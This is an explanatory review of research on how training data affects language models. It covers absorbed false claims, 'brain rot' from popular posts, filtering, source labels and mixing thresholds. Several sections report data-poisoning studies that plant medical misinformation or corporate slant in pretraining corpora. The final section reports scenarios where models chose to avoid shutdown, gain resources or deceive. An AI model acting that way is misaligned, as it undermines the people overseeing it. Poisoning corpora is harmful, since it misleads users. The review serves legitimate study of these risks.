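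At the first check, the models trained on false posts answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies. By the end, they did so in only 3. Most of the replies that had been 183 became 133, which is still above both thresholds, so those outcomes were still wrong. Over the same period, wrong outcomes under the rule rose from 78 to 86 out of 96.

The false posts don't explain that rise, since wrong outcomes also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68. The neutrally trained models often answered 133 too, without having seen the posts. The gap between the two groups narrowed a little, from 23 to 18. Training on the corrected posts still left 48 wrong outcomes, and no model in any group answered 24 at the end. Most of the extra errors remained after the exact number had nearly disappeared.

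### Guess the Capital

The bushfire study covers one claim and one small model. Tian and Rizoiu invented a game called Guess the Capital to compare answers with decisions more systematically, and tested eight models with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on statements that gave certain countries a false capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and another copy on matching true statements. They used 1,000 such statements for each country.

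The first test checked the fact directly by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the true and false capitals as the end of a sentence. The copies trained on false statements gave the false capital the higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

The game tests whether the model uses the fact. For France, a board might hold eight city cards, including Paris and Berlin. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. Each city appears in a different combination of questions, so the correct answers would form a different pattern for each city if it were the capital. A fixed rule then picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in four places, so a single wrong answer never changes the choice. Berlin can beat Paris only if the model's answers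 match Berlin's pattern on at least two of the four questions where the two patterns differ.

| Model | Direct test: false capital after false training (%) | Game: false capital after true training (%) | Game: false capital after false training (%) | Game: right capital after true training (%) | Game: right capital after false training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
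| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B almost always favoured the false capital in the direct test, but training on false statements made it choose that capital in the game only 1.7 percentage points more often. Across all eight models, the increase ranged from 1.7 to 14.4 points.

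One reason may be that a model can often answer a question without using the false fact. When Tian and Rizoiu asked a small Qwen model for the currency of France's capital, it answered the euro. When they told it to name the capital first, it gave London, the false capital in its training text, and then the pound. They asked three such models 231 questions of this kind. The answers matched the false capital 63 times when the model had to name the capital first, and once when it didn't.

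Training on false data also caused errors with no obvious connection to the false claim. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best overall match may be a third city, and that final choice alone would give no reason to suspect a false belief about Berlin.

The game used much more false text than the bushfire study. False statements made up about 35% of the smallest model's training tokens and outnumbered true statements about the same countries by two to one. The game is therefore better evidence that a model's direct answers predict its decisions poorly than of how much false text a model can tolerate.

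#### Right answers and changed decisions

A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. Tian and Rizoiu trained two of the small Qwen models on half as many false statements, using 11 countries in each of three runs. Each model still passed the direct test in 15 of the 33 cases, favouring the true capital over the false one. They then counted the boards on which the copy trained on true statements chose the true capital and the copy trained on false statements chose the false one. The smaller model had 63 such boards, and 26 of them involved countries for which it had passed the direct test. For the larger model, it was 12 of 18. Two copies both trained on true statements differed in this way on at most about three boards.

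The direct test shows only which capital the model considers more probable. For the countries that passed, the smaller model originally assigned the true capital, on average, about 100 million times the per-token probability of the false one. After training on false claims, that ratio fell to 1.16. The model still gave the right answer, but by such a small margin that a different question could produce the wrong one.

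A developer who wants to know whether an assistant has absorbed the bracket myth should therefore ask it about tax brackets directly and also test the advice it gives. For example, the developer could describe a nurse whose promotion would take her just over a threshold, and see whether the assistant tells her to accept. Both tests are needed because an assistant may pass either one and fail the other.

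#### After correction

Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair a model by training it on the true statements. In one version, false statements had replaced the true ones in the original training text. The corrected model favoured the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but in the game it chose the right card only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A copy that had never seen the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training.

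After the correction, the model's yes-or-no answers were almost random, although it had played well before. It hadn't gone back to the false capitals, which it chose on only 25 of 825 boards. The direct test therefore showed a recovery even though the model could no longer play the game. When the original training text contained both true and false statements, as a real corpus would, game accuracy fell less after correction, from 88.8% to 82.7%. Both results come from one small model, so they may not apply to larger ones.

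### Training on short, popular posts

The failed repair damaged the model's ability without bringing back the false belief. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, looked for damage of this kind after training on ordinary social-media posts. They started with a million public posts from Twitter/X and defined junk in two ways:

- By engagement: posts under 30 tokens long with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. The control posts were over 100 tokens long and had none.
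- By content: posts that GPT-4o mini labelled as junk, for instance because they contained clickbait, conspiracy theories or unsupported claims. The control posts were ones it labelled high-quality. Its labels agreed with those of human annotators 76% of the time.

Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. The researchers trained four assistant models on each set, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 example instructions and answers. For one model, Llama 3 8B, they also tried training on random posts and on a sample of ordinary web pages. The table shows Llama 3 8B's scores for answering school science questions with step-by-step reasoning, finding information in long texts, and complying with harmful requests (for this last score, higher is worse).

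| Extra training text | Science reasoning | Long-context retrieval | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Long, unpopular posts | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Posts labelled junk | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| Posts labelled high-quality | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |

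Short, popular posts did the most damage on all three tests. Some of the damage came from the extra training itself, since training on ordinary web pages caused about half as large a drop in reasoning. Posts labelled high-quality raised compliance with harmful requests almost as much as posts labelled junk, so the loss of safety wasn't specific to junk. The drop in retrieval is easier to attribute to junk, because ordinary web pages and both kinds of control post left retrieval scores close to the original.

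Llama 3 8B was the most sensitive of the four models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.5 on reasoning after training on short, popular posts, compared with 88.0 after training on control posts. Llama did about as well as on control posts alone when only a fifth of its training text was short, popular posts and the rest was control posts. Training at a tenth of the learning rate cut the difference in retrieval from 18.7 points to 4.3, but the model also learned the posts less well.

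The engagement definition of junk doesn't depend on accuracy. A correct one-line post about tax from the commentator would count as junk if it got a thousand likes. When Xing and colleagues tested popularity and length separately, popularity harmed reasoning more, while shortness harmed retrieval more. They don't know exactly why popularity matters. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, which might be part of the reason.

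The researchers also gave the models a personality questionnaire, but the results were erratic. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on short, popular posts, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts. Qwen2.5-7B's score barely changed.

#### Lost ability and false belief

A model can do worse on science questions without having adopted false claims from its training text. Xing and colleagues had GPT-4o mini classify the wrong answers that Llama gave after training on short, popular posts. In about three quarters of them, Llama hadn't reasoned before answering. Only 12% contained a factual error, though such errors are hard to spot in an answer without reasoning. Llama seems mainly to have learned to keep its answers as short as the posts. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't isolate the effect of misinformation.

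A model can also learn a false claim without a broad exam revealing it. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on text that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model then favoured the wrong location in all 12 of their direct tests, yet it correctly answered both questions about the spleen's location on the broad exam MMLU. Its overall MMLU score fell by 8.0 points, but training on accurate text about the spleen lowered the score by 7.8 points, so the drop mostly reflected the extra training rather than the false claim.

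A developer who adds forum posts to the training data could end up with an assistant that has learned false claims and also learned to skip its reasoning. Such an assistant might repeat the myth that a raise into a higher tax bracket can reduce take-home pay, in a case where calculating the pay would have exposed the error. The developer would need separate tests to tell whether the assistant has learned the myth or has just stopped doing the calculation.

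#### Attempted repairs

Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model trained on short, popular posts. Having the model criticise and revise its own answers increased its error rate. Criticism from GPT-4o mini worked better, and after six rounds the model skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model. However, GPT-4o mini may also have supplied some of the missing knowledge and logic.

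Further training only partly restored the model's scores. Increasing the fine-tuning set from 5,000 to 50,000 example instructions worked better than continued pretraining on clean web pages. Even then, the model remained 17.3 points below the original in science reasoning and 9 points below it in retrieval, and its score for harmful compliance was 17.4 points worse. Some of this gap may come from continued pretraining in general, since training on the control posts had worsened the model's scores on the same tests by 5.1, 4.2 and 6.6 points. The repairs were also small compared with the post-training of a commercial assistant.

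### False and slanted text in a larger corpus

These experiments introduced the posts late in training, in a small batch of text. In the bushfire study, nothing in that batch directly rebutted the arson story, and Tian and Rizoiu had left out the one rebuttal they found among the posts. In a pretraining corpus, by contrast, a forum thread would be mixed with trillions of tokens of other text, some of which contradicts it, and training would continue for a long time afterward.

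In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public training corpus, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered corpus were more likely to spread medical errors. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change.

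The false text had this effect even though the corpus contained a lot of expert writing. The study's supplement shows that most mentions of medical concepts in The Pile come from PubMed's biomedical papers and abstracts. But the misinformation concerned selected medical topics, so it made up more than 0.001% of the text on those topics. The bracket myth could likewise be a tiny part of a corpus and still make up much of its text about pay rises and tax.

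Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how the amount of slanted text affects a model and how long the effect lasts. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text, adding a small amount of text that favoured one company over a rival. Without the added text, the largest model preferred the favoured company in 52.5% of comparisons, which is close to chance. It did so in 63.7% with 0.001% slanted text and in 71.5% with 0.1%, so a hundredfold increase in slanted text less than doubled the shift from the baseline.

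Most of the effect disappeared after fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples. In the largest model, it fell to about 2 or 3 points at every dose. In the smallest, with 65 million parameters, about 40% of the effect remained at the highest dose. This is encouraging because commercial models are much larger and go through far more post-training. But Graf and colleagues measured the preference by comparing the probabilities of two answers, and a similar test in the capital game missed some changes in decisions.

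A slant can also survive later fine-tuning. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, then gave it standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news and ordinary Chinese web text also made the model more favourable, but less strongly.

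The two studies differ in several ways that could explain why the slant lasted in one and mostly faded in the other. Llama 2 had previously been trained on relatively little Chinese text, so there was less to counteract the articles. English post-training may also have had little effect on its answers in Chinese. Government scripts also repeat the same claims in similar words, which makes them more like coherent errors than scattered ones. Waight and colleagues don't know how closely their procedure resembles the training of commercial models.

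None of these experiments tests what the forums contribute to a model during pretraining. Those that used real posts trained a finished model on them, and the two that altered a pretraining corpus used text chosen to mislead or persuade. To measure the forums' contribution, researchers would have to pretrain one model with the threads and another without them, keeping the commentator's posts, the textbooks and the tax-office pages in both. They would also have to test the models' advice as well as their answers. Until someone does so, a developer who filters out the forums can't be sure how many errors that prevents or how much of the accountants' knowledge the model loses.

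## Choosing, labelling and mixing the training data

Even without that experiment, the developer has to decide whether to leave the forums out, label them, or change their share of the corpus. Researchers have tested all three options, but mostly for their effect on a model's capabilities. Hardly anyone has checked whether the model absorbs fewer false claims.

### What to leave out

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual way to filter a corpus. The developer chooses a reference set of text he considers good and trains a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page by how likely it is to belong to the reference set, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages. A perfect classifier would give page x the score

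s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how common such a page is in the reference set and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web. A kind of page that is four times as common in the reference set scores 0.8. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. It affects the score only if accurate pages look different from inaccurate ones. One popular reference set combines machine-written answers with posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a subreddit where users explain things in simple terms, so a page can do well by resembling a good forum post.

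This kind of filtering raises test scores. Nait Saada and colleagues found that models with 350 million parameters generally did better on school science questions as the filter got stricter. But with most reference sets, the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself. The filter apparently helps more by removing bad pages than by finding pages like the reference set.

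They also checked whether the scores measure quality in a stronger sense. Clean text should be easier to learn from, so a model trained on it should beat a model trained on messy text, even when both are tested on messy text. This was true when the researchers made their own mixtures of clean and corrupted documents, but not when they ranked pages by the classifier's score. They think the score mostly reflects style and subject.

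#### The advantage of sounding like Wikipedia

Some classifiers imitate a language model's ratings instead. For the corpus FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a small classifier learned to reproduce the ratings. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this classifier and two similar ones on 100,000 web pages. They had another model rewrite each page in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information, then scored both versions.

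The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. With the usual cut-off of 3, between 5% and 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined. Some pages may have deserved their higher scores, since rewriting can make a text clearer. But rewriting would not normally have corrected a page's errors, and the bracket myth could pass the filter more easily as an encyclopaedia entry than as a rant.

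Quality filters can also remove expert content because it is written casually. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites research in which classifier-based filters removed good text written in dialect or colloquial language. Such a filter could easily exclude text by an accountant who types without capitals and keep text by someone who writes well but knows less.

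A filter also changes the mix of subjects and formats, whether or not the developer intends it to. Wettig and colleagues got up to 84% of the benefit of FineWeb-Edu's filter by reproducing the mix it creates while ignoring its scores for individual pages. Much of the filter's benefit may therefore come from picking more pages about science and fewer about shopping, rather than from picking better pages.

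#### Moderators and votes

On some forums, moderation and votes are better evidence of an answer's quality than its prose. Moderators of r/AskHistorians, a subreddit for questions about history, enforce strict rules to keep the discussion serious and factually correct, and users vote on the answers. For *Knowledge Acquisition through Continued Pretraining is Difficult* (2024), Hoffbauer, Sawicki and colleagues collected about 116,000 questions and 384,000 answers from the subreddit. They dropped unpopular posts and questions with fewer than two direct answers, then used a language model to judge the remaining questions. This left 34,631 questions and about 100,000 answers.

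A developer who drops every forum loses all of this, along with the accountants' posts, but he could instead decide forum by forum. *WorldPM* (2025) describes an experiment on pairs of forum answers, one preferred to the other. The researchers removed pairs where an existing model ranked the other answer higher. This helped a lot with data from Quora but much less with data from StackExchange, which they attribute to StackExchange's stricter quality control. They were training a model to predict preferences, so the result may not apply to pretraining.

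A filter based on votes is only as reliable as the voters' knowledge. If most users of a tax forum believe the bracket myth, they will probably vote for it, and the filter would then keep the myth and drop the correction.

#### Keeping everything

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) question whether developers with enough computing power should filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest version kept 2.1% of the tokens. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

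The smallest models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered ones. Larger models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order. One likely reason is that a strict filter leaves little text, and a model gains less each time it sees the same text again. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter could become the better choice once training uses around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

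They measured success mainly by how well the models predicted cleaner text, and that score would barely change if a model had learned the bracket myth. They also accept that false text that looks just like good text is an exception and could do harm. They didn't find large amounts of it in Common Crawl, but a common misconception written in decent prose is text of this kind.

#### Keeping bad examples on purpose

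Bad text may also be worth keeping because it is bad. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li and colleagues started with about 20 billion tokens of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. They kept the clean text the same, so any change came from the addition. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activations away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of their two tests.

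| Treatment | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic before treatment, but less toxic than the model without it after every treatment. Li and colleagues attribute this to models representing toxicity more distinctly when they have seen more of it. A rare concept shares its representation space with other concepts, so suppressing it does more damage to them. Steering worked best when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, and the benefit shrank above that. Strong steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

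People who favour filtering can point to the first row. A developer who keeps toxic text needs the treatment to work and keep working. Li and colleagues cite evidence that post-training bypasses a model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and that later fine-tuning can bring the toxic output back. They take this as a reason to help the model recognise toxicity, but it is also a good reason to leave toxic text out of the training data.

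It is unclear whether any of this applies to errors, since false claims about tax brackets and broken mirrors may have nothing in common except being false. A model needs to see the tax bracket myth in its training data to recognise it, but pages that debunk the myth would be enough. A crude filter that deletes every page stating the myth would delete those pages too.

### Labelling the sources

A developer who keeps the forums can label each text with its source. In 2019 Nitish Shirish Keskar and colleagues trained a model on text that began with a code for its source or type, then used the codes to control what the model wrote. In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used a similar method, called conditional training, to make models less harmful. A scoring program rated each stretch of training text, and the researchers put a good or bad marker in front of it. After training, they gave the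 model the good marker and had it continue from there. The model still learns from the bad text, but it learns to associate that text with the bad marker.

Li and colleagues tested a similar method, which starts each post with a sentence stating whether the post is toxic. When the prompt included the sentence used for non-toxic posts, the toxicity score was 19.0, compared with 41.4 for the untreated model trained on clean text. On their other test, the method hardly helped (30.1 compared with 31.2).

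Someone has to judge every passage before adding these labels, and false claims are much harder to identify than insults. It is easier to label each passage with the name of its source.

#### Junk text and the room for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found in *Physics of Language Models* that even a meaningless label can help. They trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, which let them calculate how much information a model had stored. A model could store about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about one bit when each appeared 100 times.

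They then made seven-eighths of the training tokens junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million other invented people. The same person would rarely appear twice, so learning about them would be of almost no use to the model. The table compares the storage of useful facts with that of a model trained without junk on 100 exposures to each fact.

| The other seven-eighths of the text | Meetings with each useful fact | Reduction in useful facts stored |
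|---|---|---|
| Junk | 100 | 20-fold |
| Junk | 300 | 3-fold |
| Junk | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| Junk, with a marker on the useful text | 100 | 2-fold |
| Junk, with a marker on the useful text | 300 | None |
| The same 1,000 people over and over | 100 | None |

The marker was a special token at the start of each useful biography. The model was given no explanation of the token, so it had to learn during training that text after the marker was worth memorizing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that web addresses would have the same effect, for example if every Wikipedia paragraph began with "wikipedia.org", but they didn't test real addresses.

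The junk in this experiment was useless but not false. It resembles forum posts in which people describe their own payslips once. The last row is closer to the bracket myth, which many people repeat in different words. Text of that kind took up almost no room, but a model would learn its claims very thoroughly. A marker that frees up room for the commentator's facts might therefore have no effect on the myth.

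#### Web addresses in pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried the idea on real web text. For the first 90% of training, each document began with the name of its website, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model saw the name but didn't have to predict it. For the last 10%, called the cooldown, they left the names out so the model would also work for users who don't supply one. Without the cooldown, the model did much worse on ordinary prompts. It scored 28.8% on one set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model trained normally.

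With the cooldown, a model with 1.6 billion parameters scored an average of 56.7% on ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens. A normally trained model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so adding website names cut the data needed by a third. Scrambled addresses that the model couldn't read also worked. Gao and colleagues conclude that the names help mainly by showing the model which documents belong together.

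Putting a website's name in front of a question can also steer the finished model. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% with no name, 60.9% with a trivia site's address, and 53.6% with 4chan's. Invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, work too. In the mixture formula, an address gives some sources more weight, which helps only on questions where those sources do better.

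#### Which labels help

Two later papers from overlapping teams seem to disagree about labels for quality. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. Including full web addresses sped up training, so that 60 billion tokens with addresses matched 100 billion without them, but quality scores and labels for topic and format did not speed it up. The addresses helped only when the test prompt included five worked examples. With the question alone, the model trained with addresses scored 46.9% on average, against 46.7% for normal training. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain Gao and colleagues found, perhaps because they used different data and scoring.

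Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, used almost the same set-up and found that quality scores can help as much as addresses if the scores are detailed enough. Scores rounded to whole numbers had no effect. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages rated 3 or above, so rounding sorts them into three groups. With scores at least ten times as fine, the model after 60 billion tokens again matched one trained normally on 100 billion. Fine-grained topic labels also helped, but less. Using addresses and fine scores together removed the benefit by the end of training.

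The papers agree about coarse scores, and only the second tested fine ones. Their agreement is bad news for a developer who wants to mark everything as "reliable" or "unreliable", because a two-value label is about as coarse as possible. The website, subforum and perhaps username would provide more information, and the developer could add them without judging anyone's accuracy.

#### Efficiency or belief

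These labelling experiments are almost entirely about efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from the same text, as measured by tests that cover school science, common sense and general knowledge. None of the researchers planted a false claim in the low-quality sources to check whether labels stopped the model from absorbing it.

The closest measure is TruthfulQA, one of the ten tests Gao and colleagues used. Training with website names raised the score from 35.2% to 38.5%. But with 817 questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, and the researchers trained each model only once. Normal training on 50% more text gave 37.8%, as did a stricter quality filter, so the gain may simply come from the model learning more in general.

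The fine-tuning experiments with reliable and unreliable tags did measure belief, and they found a small effect in a much simpler setting. The effect might be stronger in pretraining, since a model sees far more documents from each source, but the cooldown might weaken it, because the forum's claims come back without a label just before training ends. To find out, someone would have to pretrain one model with labels and one without, then ask both about the bracket myth with no address in the prompt.

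### How much of each source

Even a well-labelled source can be too small to improve a model's accuracy. Hoffbauer and colleagues fine-tuned a model with seven billion parameters on their history answers and tested it on 100 facts from that text. The model picked up the forum's writing style, but its accuracy went from 31% to 29%, and to 28% after further training on which answers users preferred. Drops that small could be due to chance, but there was clearly no large gain. Accuracy reached 49% only when they deliberately overtrained the model on a subset of the data.

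#### A threshold for learning facts

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025) found that a model can learn almost nothing from a small source during pretraining until the source's share of the data passes a threshold. They mixed biographies of invented people with web text in different proportions. A model with 410 million parameters remembered almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the text or less, but got 80% of the details right when they made up 40%.

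Training for longer barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model could still reproduce almost none of them after four times as much training, even though each had appeared hundreds of times. A fact's share of the training text matters more than the total number of times it appears.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to someone packing a bag. It has limited room, and training favours whatever lowers the prediction error most for the space it takes up. General patterns in web text come first because they help with nearly every sentence. As the model gets larger, it runs out of patterns that are cheap to store, and eventually a rare fact becomes the better use of the remaining room. The frequency at which this happens is

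f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Here M is the size of the model and α describes how quickly its error on web text falls as it grows. The measurements of α predicted an exponent of 1.28, and a direct estimate from the facts each model had learned gave 1.15. Doubling the size of a model therefore lets it learn facts that are a little less than half as common. Several families of open models showed a similar pattern with facts from Wikipedia.

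#### The commentator below the threshold

The experiment's figures imply that each biography had to appear between 2,300 and 3,100 times per trillion tokens for the model with 410 million parameters to learn it. Suppose a much larger model needs only ten appearances per trillion words, and the commentator has written 1,000 posts of 1,000 words, each making a point that nobody else makes. In a corpus of a trillion words, each point appears only once, so the model learns none of them.

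The developer has several ways to reach ten appearances:

- He can include every post ten times. Her share of the corpus rises from one word in a million to one in 100,000.
- He can keep only her best 100 posts and include each ten times. Her share stays the same, but the other 900 points are lost.
- He can restate every point in 100 words, in ten different versions. Her share stays the same and he keeps all the points, but only in a short form.
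- He can train a model about 7.4 times as large, which brings the threshold down to one appearance.

Gu and colleagues tested the second and third methods. They continued training a model on Wikipedia biographies mixed into ordinary text. Removing half of the biographies made the model learn four times as many facts, since each remaining biography came up more often. Adding short entries with just a name, birth date and occupation helped even more. When these entries came to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts.

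If 1,000 threads repeat the bracket myth, it appears 100 times as often as the threshold requires, however small a part of the corpus those threads are. Points that the commentator shares with textbooks and tax offices are also safe, because those sources add to the count. The threshold mostly affects the points only she has noticed, which are the main reason to include her writing in the corpus.

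Real text won't have such a sharp threshold, because some facts are harder to learn than others. Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less visible in a varied source. They also found a threshold for one simple skill, calculating the slope of a line, but nobody has looked for one in anything like the commentator's judgement.

#### Choosing a mix with small models

Developers often choose the proportions of a training mix by testing them on small models first. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 tiny models on different mixes and used the results to predict the best mix for each test. For the broad exam MMLU, it had more academic writing and question-and-answer forums, while for a test of everyday common sense, it had far more tutorials. A mix chosen for both tests raised a larger model's average score from 51.6% to 54.6%.

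Because of the threshold, using a tiny model to judge a small source is risky. The tiny model may learn nothing from the commentator's posts, which would make them look worthless even if a large model would have learned a great deal from them. Tests such as MMLU also have no questions that only she could answer.

### Tracing an answer back to documents

If the finished assistant repeats the bracket myth, the developer will want to know which documents the myth came from. Researchers try to find out through data attribution. In principle, he could remove one document, retrain the model and see how much the answer changed. He can't do that for billions of documents, so researchers estimate the result. A common method calculates how training on a document would change the model's parameters and whether that change would make the answer more likely.

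Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that developers should use these estimates to learn what kinds of text are worth including, but they caution that the most influential documents often don't contain the fact in question. These documents may just mention the same people or describe a similar relationship. A search for the source of the bracket myth could turn up correct pages about tax brackets, because those pages helped the model write fluently about the subject.

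Removing the documents ranked as most influential may not help much either. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced a small model's toxic output to its training text. Dropping the top 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half the documents cut it by 33% but made the model much worse at predicting text. The influence scores did not distinguish toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers instead targeted about 2% of the tokens during training, toxicity fell four- to ten-fold.

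The influence of a group of documents also isn't the sum of their separate scores. If 1,000 threads repeat the myth, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each could look harmless. A document that mattered in one training run may not matter in the next if the model can learn the same thing from other documents. Developers can use attribution to decide where to look, but they still have to change the data and train again to test their guess.

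### What to do with the posts and the threads

The commentator's posts are the obvious text to repeat, especially those making points that only she makes. Repetition does little for what every textbook explains. It also reinforces whatever else is in the posts, including her sarcasm and any bad habits, such as never adjusting for inflation. Keeping her posts to a small share of the whole corpus should limit this, though nobody has measured how small that share needs to be.

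Labels are easy to add, and the developer could put the website's name on every document, then leave the names out for the last part of training. The main risk is that he will expect too much from them, because they may make the model learn faster without making it any less likely to absorb the forums' errors. A forum's name also doesn't distinguish the accountants from everyone else who posts there, so he might add usernames or vote counts, though none of these experiments tried that.

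Rewriting works best for the accountants' answers. A short, clear version of a good payroll answer gets past the quality filter and takes up less room, so it can appear more often. However, the model doing the rewriting can add its own mistakes and attitudes. Rewriting also hides where a claim came from. Turning a wrong answer into neat, formal prose removes the one cue that might have led the model being trained to discount it. The developer should therefore rewrite only answers that someone has checked, which limits how many he can use.

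Removing chatter that teaches nothing is reasonable for a small model but perhaps not worthwhile for a very large one. Dropping whole forums loses too much expertise, and dropping badly written posts removes posts by the wrong people. For the bracket myth, the developer could drop threads where everybody agrees with it and keep those where somebody explains the mistake, so that the model still learns what the myth is and why it is wrong. He can do that only because he already knows the answer, and if he shares a misconception with the forums, he will keep the wrong threads.

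## What post-training can and cannot correct

Whatever the developer does with the corpus, the base model will probably absorb some of the forums' mistakes. He'll hope that post-training removes them, but researchers disagree about how much it can correct.

### Does post-training swamp the corpus?

Some alignment researchers think post-training far outweighs the influence of the pretraining corpus. They have argued this mostly in informal discussion, using a toy model with a good persona and a bad one. In that model, more text about AIs behaving badly might shift the odds toward the bad persona by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four. Post-training applies many orders of magnitude more pressure, so on this view the model still ends up with the persona that post-training favours.

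One reply is that post-training can only choose between personas that behave differently during training. Suppose a third persona answers every post-training question as the good one does but makes mistakes on other questions. Post-training could multiply the good persona's odds against the bad one by a million and still leave its odds against the third unchanged from pretraining. In the tax example, the third persona is an assistant that has learned to answer "no" to the bracket question but still tells people to be wary of promotions.

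In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on machine-written documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave, and then fine-tuned them. Two models given identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if the earlier documents had described different specs.

#### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether the corpus still matters after post-training. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only what the text said about AI. One version used ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI by dropping about 9% of the documents. The other two used ordinary web text plus about 1% machine-written documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, in which the AIs behaved badly for one version and well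 for the other.

They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action always had some appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown or gaining resources. The added documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Article scenarios (%) | Textbook scenarios (%) |
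|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When asked in the system prompt to behave well, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad action in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model that had trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

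Post-training left that large difference in place, but it hardly addressed the behaviour being tested. Its safety examples mostly concerned toxic language and users seeking dangerous help, whereas the test scenarios concerned deception and the pursuit of power. It also included no reinforcement learning, which leading developers use heavily. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the corpus's influence would outweigh post-training aimed at the same behaviour. Tice and colleagues don't argue that it would, and they recommend using their method in addition to post-training.

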